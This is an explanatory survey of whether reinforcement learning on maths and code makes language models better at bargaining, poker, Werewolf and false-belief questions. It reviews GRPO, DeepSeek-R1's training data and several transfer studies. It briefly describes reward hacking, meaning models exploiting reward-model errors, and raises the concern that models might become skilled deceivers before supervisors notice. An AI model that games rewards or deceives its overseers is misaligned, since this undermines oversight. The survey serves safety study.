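# Does reinforcement learning on mathematics and code make language models better at negotiation, bluffing and social reasoning?

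## Training on checkable answers, and the social tasks it leaves out

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models by having a program check their answers and set the reward. Developers apply it mainly to mathematics and code, and much of the progress in language models since late 2024 has come from it. It is much less clear whether the models also became better at bluffing, haggling or working out what somebody else believes, skills that mathematics problems do not obviously exercise.

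### From predicting text to checking answers

Language model training starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge amount of text. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its model DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a substantial amount of mathematics and code. Presumably the text also included plenty of novels, arguments and poker advice, so a model has some material for learning social reasoning before any reinforcement learning begins.

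A pretrained language model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. Instruction tuning closes most of that gap by training the model to reproduce good responses to a collection of requests. Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. But the reward model only estimates human approval, and Guo and colleagues observed that language models learn to exploit its errors when training runs long enough, a problem known as reward hacking.

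Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that gives a fixed reward if it can confirm that the answer is correct, and zero otherwise. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name, though researchers had already done much the same for mathematics alone. For a mathematics problem, the model writes its final answer in a set place, such as a box, and the program compares it with the known solution. For a programming problem, the program compiles the model's code and runs it against a list of tests.

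The best-documented early demonstration is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo and colleagues trained directly from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3, with no instruction tuning in between. Training rewarded correct answers and a required layout, with the reasoning before the answer, but included no demonstrations of how to reason. Over the training run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens as it began rechecking its steps and trying other approaches. Researchers use the term "reasoning model" for a model that has learned to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

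The better-known DeepSeek-R1 was trained with verifiable rewards, but also with further instruction tuning and rewards from models of human preference. So if it plays poker better than DeepSeek-V3, the training on mathematics and code may not be the reason, and isolating its effect takes more careful comparisons.

### One training step, with numbers

DeepSeek trained both R1 models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Any such algorithm needs a baseline to compare rewards against, because a reward of 1 means little on a problem the model always solves and a lot on one it usually fails. The older standard method trains another network, typically about as large as the language model, to estimate the baseline. To save computation, GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and uses the average reward of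 those answers as the baseline.

Suppose the model answers one problem eight times and gets it right three times. The program gives each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0, the version of GRPO that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around that mean, is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, about 0.484. Each answer then gets an advantage:

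advantage = (reward − group mean) / standard deviation

| Answers | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 correct | 1 | +0.625 | +1.29 |
| 5 wrong | 0 | −0.375 | −0.77 |

Every token in an answer receives the advantage of the whole answer. The update changes the weights to make the tokens of the three correct answers more likely and those of the five wrong answers less likely, in proportion to their advantages. This is crude because a wrong answer may contain nine good steps and one mistake, and the update makes all ten less likely. Over very many problems, though, good steps appear more often in correct answers, so these misplaced penalties average out.

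Two safeguards keep a single update from damaging the model. The first is that the formula gives no further credit once a token's probability has moved by more than a set ratio from its value when the model produced the answers. The second is a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a stored earlier copy.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of enlarging advantages on questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. If one answer out of eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.65, twice the figure in the table. If none or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method can therefore only strengthen what the model already manages some of the time. According to Guo and colleagues, pretraining supplies the plausible attempts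 and reinforcement learning picks out the good ones.

### Why mathematics and code came first

DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps, each with 32 problems and 16 answers per problem. That comes to about 5.3 million answers, and no human graded any of them.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, names three conditions for large-scale practice in his post *Verifiability*, quoted by Willison on 16 November 2025. The model must be able to start a new attempt, it must be able to make a great many attempts, and an automatic process must score each one. Mathematics and code meet all three conditions easily. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that mathematics problems are well-posed and have unambiguous solutions, and that checking an answer often means checking a single number or expression.

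No program can tell a good essay from a dull one, so developers score writing with a reward model instead, which brings back the problem of reward hacking. For this reason, Guo and colleagues used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of DeepSeek-R1's final round of reinforcement learning.

### What the social tasks look like

It is tempting to put social skills in the same box as essay writing. For the tasks that researchers use most, that is wrong.

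The classic test of theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want or intend, is a question about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back? The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. A model that only tracks the marble would answer "the box". *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) also uses the second-order version, which asks what one character thinks that another believes. A program can check "the basket" as easily as it can check a sum, and researchers have already trained models on answers like this. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) describes verifiable-reward training on theory-of-mind questions, and *Learning Perception to Action Rules through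 Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) applies GRPO to four sets of theory-of-mind questions.

Poker adds an opponent with hidden cards. Suppose a player with a worthless hand bets 10 chips into a pot of 10. If the opponent folds more than half the time, the bluff makes money on average. But an opponent who notices the habit will start to call, so a good player mixes bluffs and honest bets at random, in set proportions (a mixed strategy). The result, a number of chips, is objective but very noisy, because a sound decision often loses the hand. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where language models compete at games. Each pair of models played 20,000 hands, with every sequence of cards dealt twice and the seats swapped to cancel out some of the luck.

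In a hidden-role game, a secret minority deceives a majority that is trying to identify it. The same platform runs Werewolf with eight players: two werewolves, four villagers, a Doctor, and a Seer who can learn another player's role during the night. If a werewolf claims to be the Seer and says she has caught a villager lying, the real Seer must either contradict her and become the obvious target the next night, or keep quiet and let the group vote out an innocent player. A program can easily record which side wins, but it is harder to record how well each player played, since a model may argue well and still be on the losing team. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore fit a statistical model to about 31,000 games to estimate how much each language model contributes in each role.

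Price bargaining has a cleaner score. A buyer can spend up to $50, the seller will not go below $30, and neither knows the other's limit. If they settle at $35, the buyer has captured $15 of the $20 that was there to be divided. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turned exactly this fraction into a reward:

reward = (budget − price) / (budget − cost) = (50 − 35) / (50 − 30) = 0.75

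The buyer gets 0 if the talks end without a deal and −1 if it offers more than its budget. When the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, no good deal exists, and the buyer scores best by walking away. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) scores the seller instead, rewarding it for the surplus it captures. Neither formula depends on whether the negotiator told the truth.

The last type is the social dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do so. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used a version called the public goods game, with seven players who each receive 20 tokens per round. Each decides how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6, and the players in it share it equally. (Their full version also lets players choose a pool whose members can punish and reward one another.)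 With all seven in one pool, the basic payoffs are these:

| What the players do | A contributor gets | A non-contributor gets |
|---|---|---|
| All seven contribute everything | 32 | – |
| Six contribute everything, one nothing | 27.4 | 47.4 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 |

Each token that a player puts in returns only 1.6/7, about 0.23 of a token, to that player, so keeping it is always better for the individual. But if everyone keeps their tokens, they end up with 20 each when they could have had 32. The tokens are easy to count, but training on this game requires choosing whether to reward the player's own total or the group's, and the two choices would train opposite behaviour. The game also differs from the other four in what it measures. A model that contributes nothing may still understand the payoffs, so a low contribution is evidence about what the model is inclined to do, and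 only weak evidence about what it can do.

"Social" and "uncheckable" are different properties. A false-belief question is social but has an answer key, while an essay on medieval farming has no answer key and is hardly social. Some social tasks do resist checking, such as building long-term trust with suppliers or managing a meeting full of people with conflicting aims, both of which Helen Toner mentions in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. A model cannot restart a ten-year business relationship or run it five million times, as it can with poker or haggling.

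Unlike the answer to an integral, a bargaining score depends on the opponent. Training a negotiator therefore requires supplying one, and the model may simply learn that opponent's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues used another language model as the seller and had a program step in whenever the seller offered a price below cost, because otherwise the buyer could have learned to profit from the seller's mistakes. These are practical reasons why mathematics and code came first, even where a social task has a good score. The rule-based rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Zero covered mathematics, code and logical reasoning.

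### The jagged-progress hypothesis

According to the jagged-progress hypothesis, AI abilities advance at very different rates, fastest where answers can be checked. In Karpathy's version, models improve rapidly at mathematics and code, possibly beyond the level of top experts, but more slowly at tasks that require creativity, strategy, context or common sense.

People who assess the risks of AI care about this because the order in which abilities arrive changes what can go wrong. Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, argues for paying attention to that order and to the time between one ability and the next, even if AI eventually surpasses people at nearly everything. If social and strategic skill lags, there may be some years in which AI systems do advanced technical work but remain poor liars and weak negotiators, and human supervisors could use that time to learn how to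 oversee them. Supervisors would not get that time if training on mathematics and code also improved those skills. A developer who tested only for technical ability could also miss the change, because nobody had set out to train the model to deceive.

Better social reasoning would also help defend against manipulation. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues recommend Werewolf for safety research because a model has to manipulate others in one role and detect manipulation in another, so researchers can measure both without harming anyone. The public goods game has practical relevance where companies deploy many AI agents that share resources, because it then matters a good deal whether a model that can work out the profit from free-riding does so.

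## What counts as transfer, and what training on mathematics alone has shown

Transfer is a change in performance on tasks of a kind that the training did not contain, caused by that training. Measuring it takes one subtraction:

transfer = score after training − score before training

If a model playing the buyer captures 0.50 of the available surplus before training on mathematics problems and 0.62 after it, the transfer to bargaining is 0.12. This comparison only works if both versions of the model get the same prompts, the same token budget (the limit on how much a model may write before it has to answer) and, in a game, the same opponents. DeepSeek capped every answer at 8,192 tokens when it tested DeepSeek-V3, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), but let DeepSeek-R1 write up to 32,768 tokens per answer during training. Testing the two models under those different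 limits would partly measure the effect of the limits.

A model can also score higher without gaining any skill, by learning to put its answer in the format the test requires. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, trained small models on a library of more than 100 kinds of automatically generated puzzles. A correct answer earned 1.0 and a correct format earned 0.2, and rewards rose sharply at the start of training partly because the models learned the format. The problem is probably worst for models that have only been pretrained, since pretraining does not teach a model to answer in a fixed format.

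### Four designs, from strongest to weakest

| Design | What researchers compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled training experiment | One model before and after training on known, narrow data | The result may hold only for that starting model |
| Sibling comparison | A reasoning model and a non-reasoning model of the same family | The siblings usually differ in other training too |
| Thinking switch | One set of weights with its chain of thought on and off | Both settings have had the same training |
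| Correlation across models | The mathematics scores and social scores of many models | Better models tend to be better at most things |

Only the controlled training experiment directly measures the gain from training, but its weakness is that the gain differed greatly between models. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models of about the same size on the same kinds of algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems. On MATH, a separate benchmark of competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained 9.7 points and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 1.1, even though the Llama model trained for longer.

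Comparing the same model with thinking switched on and off is a clean test of whether writing out a chain of thought helps with tasks such as false-belief questions. It cannot show that training on mathematics caused any improvement, because models could reason step by step to some extent before anyone trained them with verifiable rewards. The comparison can also miss real transfer. If the training also improved the answers a model gives without thinking, the difference between the two settings leaves out the gain they share.

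Correlations between how models were trained and how they score are easy to over-interpret. Stojanovski and colleagues tested well-known models on the hard versions of their puzzles, where OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 63.5% and Meta's non-reasoning model Llama 4 Maverick scored 41.5%. The researchers took the 22-point gap as a sign that training with verifiable rewards unlocks qualitatively different capabilities. That may well be true, but different companies built the two models, and many other differences between them could contribute to the gap.

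### What DeepSeek-R1 learned besides mathematics

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 from the same pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and published the weights of both. But comparing them does not isolate the effect of training on mathematics and code, because DeepSeek's papers show that the later training of both models also included much else.

DeepSeek made R1 in four steps. It began with supervised fine-tuning, the method behind instruction tuning, on a few thousand examples of long reasoning in a conversational style. Then came a round of reinforcement learning on problems that a program could check, another round of supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning that mixed checkable problems with human preferences. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper breaks down the data as follows:

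| Subject | Examples in the large fine-tuning round | Reinforcement learning prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 26,000 |
| Code | 211,129 | 17,000 |
| Science | 10,124 | 22,000 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 15,000 |
| General | 177,812 | 66,000 |

Mathematics and code make up 75% of the fine-tuning examples. The general category, another 22%, includes creative writing, open-ended questions and role-play. (A further 12,000 reinforcement learning prompts, not in the table, dealt with harmlessness.)

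DeepSeek designed the chains of thought in its fine-tuning data to begin with who the user is, what situation they are in and what they need, including needs they have not stated. If R1 beats V3 on questions about beliefs and intentions, this practice at inferring what somebody else wants could be part of the reason. But nearly all the fine-tuning examples consist of a single question and answer, so R1 had little practice in anything like haggling. The paper warns that this may limit R1 in longer conversations.

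DeepSeek also tested the model at intermediate stages, which gives a rough idea of what each part of the training contributed. The first round of reinforcement learning used only data that rules could score, plus a small reward for keeping to one language. It raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 59.0% to 74.0%. It had little effect on two benchmarks in which a language model judges the quality of chat answers, with AlpacaEval 2.0 rising from 50.1 to 55.8 and Arena-Hard falling from 77.0 to 73.2. The final mixed round barely changed AIME accuracy but raised AlpacaEval from 62.1 to 87.6 and Arena-Hard from 75.6 to 92.3. Neither chat benchmark tests bluffing or bargaining, but the quality of R1's chat answers evidently owes a lot to training unrelated to mathematics.

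V3 has the opposite problem, because it is a control that also received reasoning training. DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to generate the mathematics, code and logic examples for V3's fine-tuning, then added reinforcement learning that included rule-based rewards for mathematics and code. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives an idea of how much the R1-generated examples helped. When DeepSeek trained an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, on such examples, its accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and its average answer became about twice as long.

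The gap between R1 and V3 is an unreliable measure of the effect of mathematical training. V3 also had some of that training, which makes the gap too small, and R1 had extra general training, which may make it too large. Outsiders cannot tell which error is bigger. This problem affects every social test that compares the two models, including the theory-of-mind tests.

DeepSeek-V3-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Zero make a cleaner comparison because they differ only in R1-Zero's rule-based reinforcement learning. But they are awkward to test in conversation. V3-Base has had no instruction tuning, and R1-Zero sometimes mixes English and Chinese in one answer. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, R1-Zero scored 46.6, compared with 83.3 for the finished R1.

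DeepSeek is unusually open about its training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the mix of tasks they train their leading models on. Sibling comparisons of those models have the same kinds of confound, but outsiders cannot list them.

### Training Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone

Huan and colleagues ran the controlled training experiment closest to this question, but it included no social tests. They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy of the model with GRPO for 140 steps, rewarding only correct answers. Two other copies had supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same problems, written by the larger Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode on for one copy and off for the other.

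The researchers then tested all the copies on mathematics, on other subjects that require reasoning, and on what they call non-reasoning tasks. The table shows most of the results, in percent:

| Test | Starting model | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning, thinking on | Fine-tuning, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | 77.2 |
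| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | 66.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

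Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every score in the table. Supervised fine-tuning on thinking traces, with the same problems and starting model, raised mathematics scores nearly as much but greatly lowered scores on non-reasoning tasks.

None of these tests measures social skill, so a model could improve on all of them and still negotiate badly. CoQA is formatted as a conversation, but its questions are about a text, and a model can answer them without working out what anybody believes. HeadQA, a set of medical exam questions left out of the table, includes some psychology questions, but these test knowledge of the subject.

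### The Transferability Index

To compare models that learned different amounts of mathematics, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. It starts from the relative gain on each test:

relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before

They average this over the tests in a group, and divide by the average for mathematics:

Transferability Index = (average relative gain on the group / average relative gain on mathematics) × 100

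The model trained with reinforcement learning had relative gains on the four non-reasoning tests of 182% on CoQA, 9.3% on MC-TACO, 1.2% on IFEval and 14.0% on HaluEval, an average of 51.6%. Its average relative gain on the four mathematics tests was 175.9%. The index is therefore 51.6 / 175.9 × 100, or 29.3. Any value above zero counts as positive transfer.

The index also depends heavily on one benchmark. CoQA accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the non-reasoning gain, because the starting model scored only 10.0 on it, which makes the relative gain large. Without CoQA, the index falls from 29.3 to 4.6. CoQA gives the model a passage and asks questions about it, so a score of 10% looks more like a failure to answer in the expected form than a failure to understand. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore be the layout effect again.

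Dividing by the mathematics gain can also make the less damaged model look worse. Fine-tuning cut the non-reasoning scores by an average of 65% with thinking on and 45% with thinking off. Yet the index is −41 for the first model and −250 for the second, because the second learned so little mathematics. The raw scores are a better guide. On those scores, reinforcement learning on mathematics improved code and science by 11 to 15 points, and most tasks further from mathematics by a few points or less.

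Huan and colleagues also calculated the index for models trained by other groups, as part of a survey of more than 20 open-weight reasoning models. In their main listing, all nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning have a negative index on non-reasoning tasks, from −3.1 to −166.3. Four of the five trained by reinforcement learning have a positive index. The fifth, DAPO-Qwen-32B, has an index of −6.8, slightly worse than two of the fine-tuned models.

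This survey is weaker evidence than the experiment on Qwen3-14B. All five reinforcement learning models started from models that were only pretrained, while seven of the nine fine-tuned models started from instruction-tuned ones. A pretrained model has more to gain from further training, and less to lose, than a model that already follows instructions well. The difference in starting models could therefore explain some of the difference that Huan and colleagues attribute to the training method.

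### Why reinforcement learning did less damage

Huan and colleagues measured how far each kind of training moved the model's internal representations. They gave the model the same queries before and after training and recorded its hidden states, the numbers that each layer computes on the way to an answer. They then reduced these to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and measured the distance between the average positions before and after training.

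On mathematics queries, the reinforcement learning model moved 8.5 units and the fine-tuned models about 20, which supports the idea that reinforcement learning preserves what the model already has. The non-reasoning queries fit this idea less well. On those, the reinforcement learning model moved almost as far as the model fine-tuned with thinking on (36.9 units against 38.2), yet its average non-reasoning score was 53.2, compared with 21.1 for the fine-tuned model, so the distance moved cannot fully explain the difference in scores.

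The evidence from the models' output is more convincing. Huan and colleagues measured how much each model's next-token probabilities differed from those of the starting model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On IFEval it was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after fine-tuning with thinking off. When the models were asked to write an email resigning from a job, only 14 tokens in the reinforcement learning model's answer had changed rank relative to the starting model's predictions, compared with 158 in a fine-tuned model's answer. Those 158 included many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively", words the model had learned to use when working through mathematics problems.

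In a later version of the work, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Huan and colleagues revise their explanation and identify on-policy training as the key mechanism, whether the training signal comes from reinforcement learning or supervised learning. Training is on-policy when the model learns from answers it has just written. Those answers are already fairly probable, so making some of them more likely changes little else. A model trained on another model's solutions has to imitate unfamiliar wording along with the mathematics. This explanation fits the original experiment, in which the model stayed close to an earlier copy of itself even though the researchers had switched off the usual penalty for drifting away from it.

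If on-policy training is what matters, good results on distant tasks come mainly from preserving abilities the model already had. A model trained this way on mathematics would probably keep whatever social skill it had from pretraining. It might or might not gain more, but small changes to its ordinary language give no particular reason to expect a large gain.

### Transfer between puzzles

*REASONING GYM* contains a finer-grained test of distance. Stojanovski and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of puzzle each, then tested them on categories they had not practised. A dash means that they did not report the combination:

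| Tested on | Before training | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithms | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 | – | 45.6 |
| Algorithms | 13.5 | 20.7 | – | 16.4 | – |
| ARC (grid patterns) | 6.5 | 4.2 | – | – | 4.3 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 | 45.2 | – | – |
| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 | – | 7.6 | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 | – | 6.8 |
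| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | 28.9 | 22.5 |

Surprisingly, training on games nearly doubled the algebra score. The results of training on algebra are the most relevant to a question about mathematical training. The benefit shrank quickly as the tasks became less like algebra, with gains of 16.6 points on arithmetic, 7.2 on algorithms and 0.8 on games, and a loss of 2.3 on ARC.

In this table, "cognition" means patterns and spatial puzzles written out as text, and the "games" are puzzles with no opponent to deceive or persuade. The table therefore shows that skills can transfer from one kind of formal puzzle to another. This makes transfer to the calculations in poker more plausible, but it isn't evidence about reading an opponent.

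### From economics problems to games

One experiment does train a model on written problems with checkable answers and then test it in games against other players. In *Reasoning Like an Economist*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model named Recon on 1,800 economics questions and kept another 300 for testing. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs, so it was already a reasoning model. They fine-tuned it on 868 correct solutions by a stronger model, then trained it with GRPO, using a program to check its answers.

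They tested each stage in two sets of games that the model had not practised. In one set, two copies of the same model play each other, and the score is how often they end in a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In the other set, the model mostly plays against GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the score is its win rate. The table adds Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary non-reasoning model of the same size:

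| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Recon's starting model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium in self-play | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Win rate over ten games | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| – negotiation | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| – Kuhn poker | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| – liar's dice | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training gave the model a general tendency to look for equilibria, which carries over to games it has never seen. The average results support this, but the results for individual games are weak evidence because the model played each game only ten times. The improvement in negotiation from 0.70 to 0.90 amounts to two more wins. In Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, the model went from three wins to seven, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 18%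 of the time. Seven wins only matched the non-reasoning model's result.

The training was also similar to the test. The 15 categories of economics questions included strategies for repeated games, and some questions described a table of payoffs in words and asked for the equilibrium. A student who had practised finding Nash equilibria on paper should find more of them when playing games. This is transfer from exercises to interaction, but the two tasks are much more alike than geometry and bluffing.

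Self-play also breaks the rule of holding opponents fixed, because the opponent changes along with the model. And a model can reach an equilibrium and still do badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium of a single round is for both players to betray each other, which leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Recon reached this equilibrium in all 20 of its trials. The score counts this as economic rationality, but people who want a cooperative assistant might not want this behavior.

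### New abilities, or the same ones more reliably

Researchers also disagree about whether verifiable-reward training, even within mathematics, teaches models to solve problems that were beyond them or only makes them succeed more often on problems they could already sometimes solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues for the second view using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct.

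Suppose a starting model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. The trained model's average success rate on a single attempt is higher, at 45% against 16%. But with 200 attempts at each problem, the starting model is almost certain to solve A and has a 98% chance of solving B at least once, so its pass@200 (the expected share of problems solved at least once) is about 99%. The trained model's pass@200 is only 50%, because training made it more reliable on A but left it unable to solve B.

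*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports this pattern across several model families, training algorithms, and benchmarks in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems than the starting models when k was small, but fewer when it was large. The starting models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. The paper concludes that the starting model limits what this training can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could go beyond that limit because it adds reasoning from outside. Such a limit would fit GRPO, because a model trained that way learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

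*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for curriculum training, in which the problems get harder as the model improves. The idea has some appeal because, after mastering easier problems, the model may occasionally solve one that was hopeless at the start, and it can then learn from that problem.

Stojanovski and colleagues also claim that a new ability appeared. Their model scored zero on one game before training and 3.3% after training on other games. However, it had only three attempts at each of 50 problems. A model that fails a problem three times might still solve it within 200 attempts, so this result cannot settle whether the ability was new.

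The dispute matters less for social tasks because the model gets only one attempt. A negotiator cannot make 200 attempts at the same deal and keep the best, and a bluffer who gets caught cannot take the bet back. Both sides agree that training improves single attempts at the kind of task it includes. The dispute does affect predictions about the limits of training. If verifiable-reward training only makes existing abilities more reliable, then training on mathematics could at most make a model more consistent in using the social reasoning it learned in pretraining, and could not teach it a new kind.

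### The missing experiment

We found no experiments that train a model only on mathematics or code and then test it on negotiation, bluffing or belief inference. One may exist, but the evidence we have on those skills is indirect. Tests of the DeepSeekMath family of models in cooperation games come close, but these games measure a model's willingness to cooperate as well as its skill.

Several other experiments train models directly on social tasks. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* reports large gains on the sets of theory-of-mind questions used in training, but the gains did not generalize beyond them. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), which trains small models to negotiate, skills transferred best between environments with a similar structure. If that holds more widely, training on mathematics should help most with the parts of a social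 task that resemble mathematics, such as working out the odds in poker.

*MARO* (2026) tests transfer in the opposite direction. It trains models on simulated social interaction and finds gains of roughly 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points in mathematics and in following instructions. This suggests that the two kinds of task share some skills, but it doesn't show that training on mathematics helps social reasoning equally, because a game with other players may require calculation, while a geometry problem requires no thought about other people.

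The missing experiment would not be hard to run, because Huan and colleagues have put models from their project online. Another group could give Qwen3-14B-Base and the copy trained on mathematics the same false-belief questions, and have both play poker and haggle against the same opponents. The group would also need a control copy, trained with rewards for layout alone, to measure how much of any improvement came from learning how to answer.

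## Inferring what other people believe

Most of the evidence on theory of mind comes from comparing finished models, or from switching one model's thinking on and off. This evidence is plentiful because belief questions are easy to write and score. Much of the apparent contradiction in the results comes from how researchers ran the tests.

### Orders of belief

The order of a belief question is the number of mental states nested in it. With a small change to the marble story, questions of different orders can have different answers. Sally puts her marble in the basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to the box, but this time Sally watches through a window without Anne noticing.

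| Question | Order | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the marble? | 0 | Box | Anne put it there |
| Where does Sally think it is? | 1 | Box | Sally saw the move |
| Where does Anne think Sally thinks it is? | 2 | Basket | Anne does not know that Sally saw the move |

A longer chain of "thinks" does not always make a question harder. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch each other see a cake being moved, the question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" is easy, because the answer is the cake's new location. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a question's effective order as the number of different events needed to settle every step of the chain. The cake question has an effective order of 1 because one event settles all four steps. The marble question has an effective order of 2. Anne's own belief depends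 on her moving the marble, but her belief about Sally's belief depends on Sally putting it in the basket, the last event Anne knows Sally saw.

### Bookkeeping and motives

Questions like these resemble logic puzzles. Once somebody has listed who saw each event, and who knew that they saw it, the answers can be worked out mechanically. You and colleagues wrote a short program that searches such a list for the event that settles each step. Given correct lists, it correctly answered all 90 questions in one of their tests.

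Inferring motives takes more than tracking who saw what. One question in ToMBench, a broad collection of theory-of-mind questions, concerns an office worker, Zhang Wei, whose performance has slipped. His manager, who has always supported him, is looking through his review form when Zhang Wei walks past. The manager looks up and nods, and the question is why. According to the answer key, the manager wants to tell Zhang Wei that he is getting a high evaluation. Another option is that the manager is just saying hello, and a list of who saw what could not rule that out.

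If training on mathematics and code helps with either kind of question, the bookkeeping kind seems the more likely one.

### Nine models on three benchmarks

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, ran the broadest comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models. They used ToMBench and two other sets of questions. HiToM is almost pure bookkeeping: five people enter a room, some of them move an object, they leave one at a time, and the questions go up to fourth order. Some of the characters also lie. ToMATO has conversations between characters played by language models, with questions about what a character thinks, wants or feels. The scores are in percent:

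| Model | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.7 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 54.7 | 79.2 | 80.3 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 74.7 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4 | 78.2 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.9 | 74.9 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 55.8 | 70.5 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 48.1 | 64.8 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 58.6 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
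| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 68.0 | 71.4 | 77.5 |

In every pairing, the reasoning model scored higher than the non-reasoning model on ToMBench but lower on ToMATO. The results on HiToM were mixed. Gong and colleagues conclude that progress in formal reasoning does not fully transfer to theory of mind.

The choice of model pairs alone prevents the comparison from isolating the effect of training on mathematics and code. The Qwen3 pairs compare the same model with thinking on and off, while the OpenAI and DeepSeek pairs compare sibling models.

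### Why R1 did so badly on HiToM
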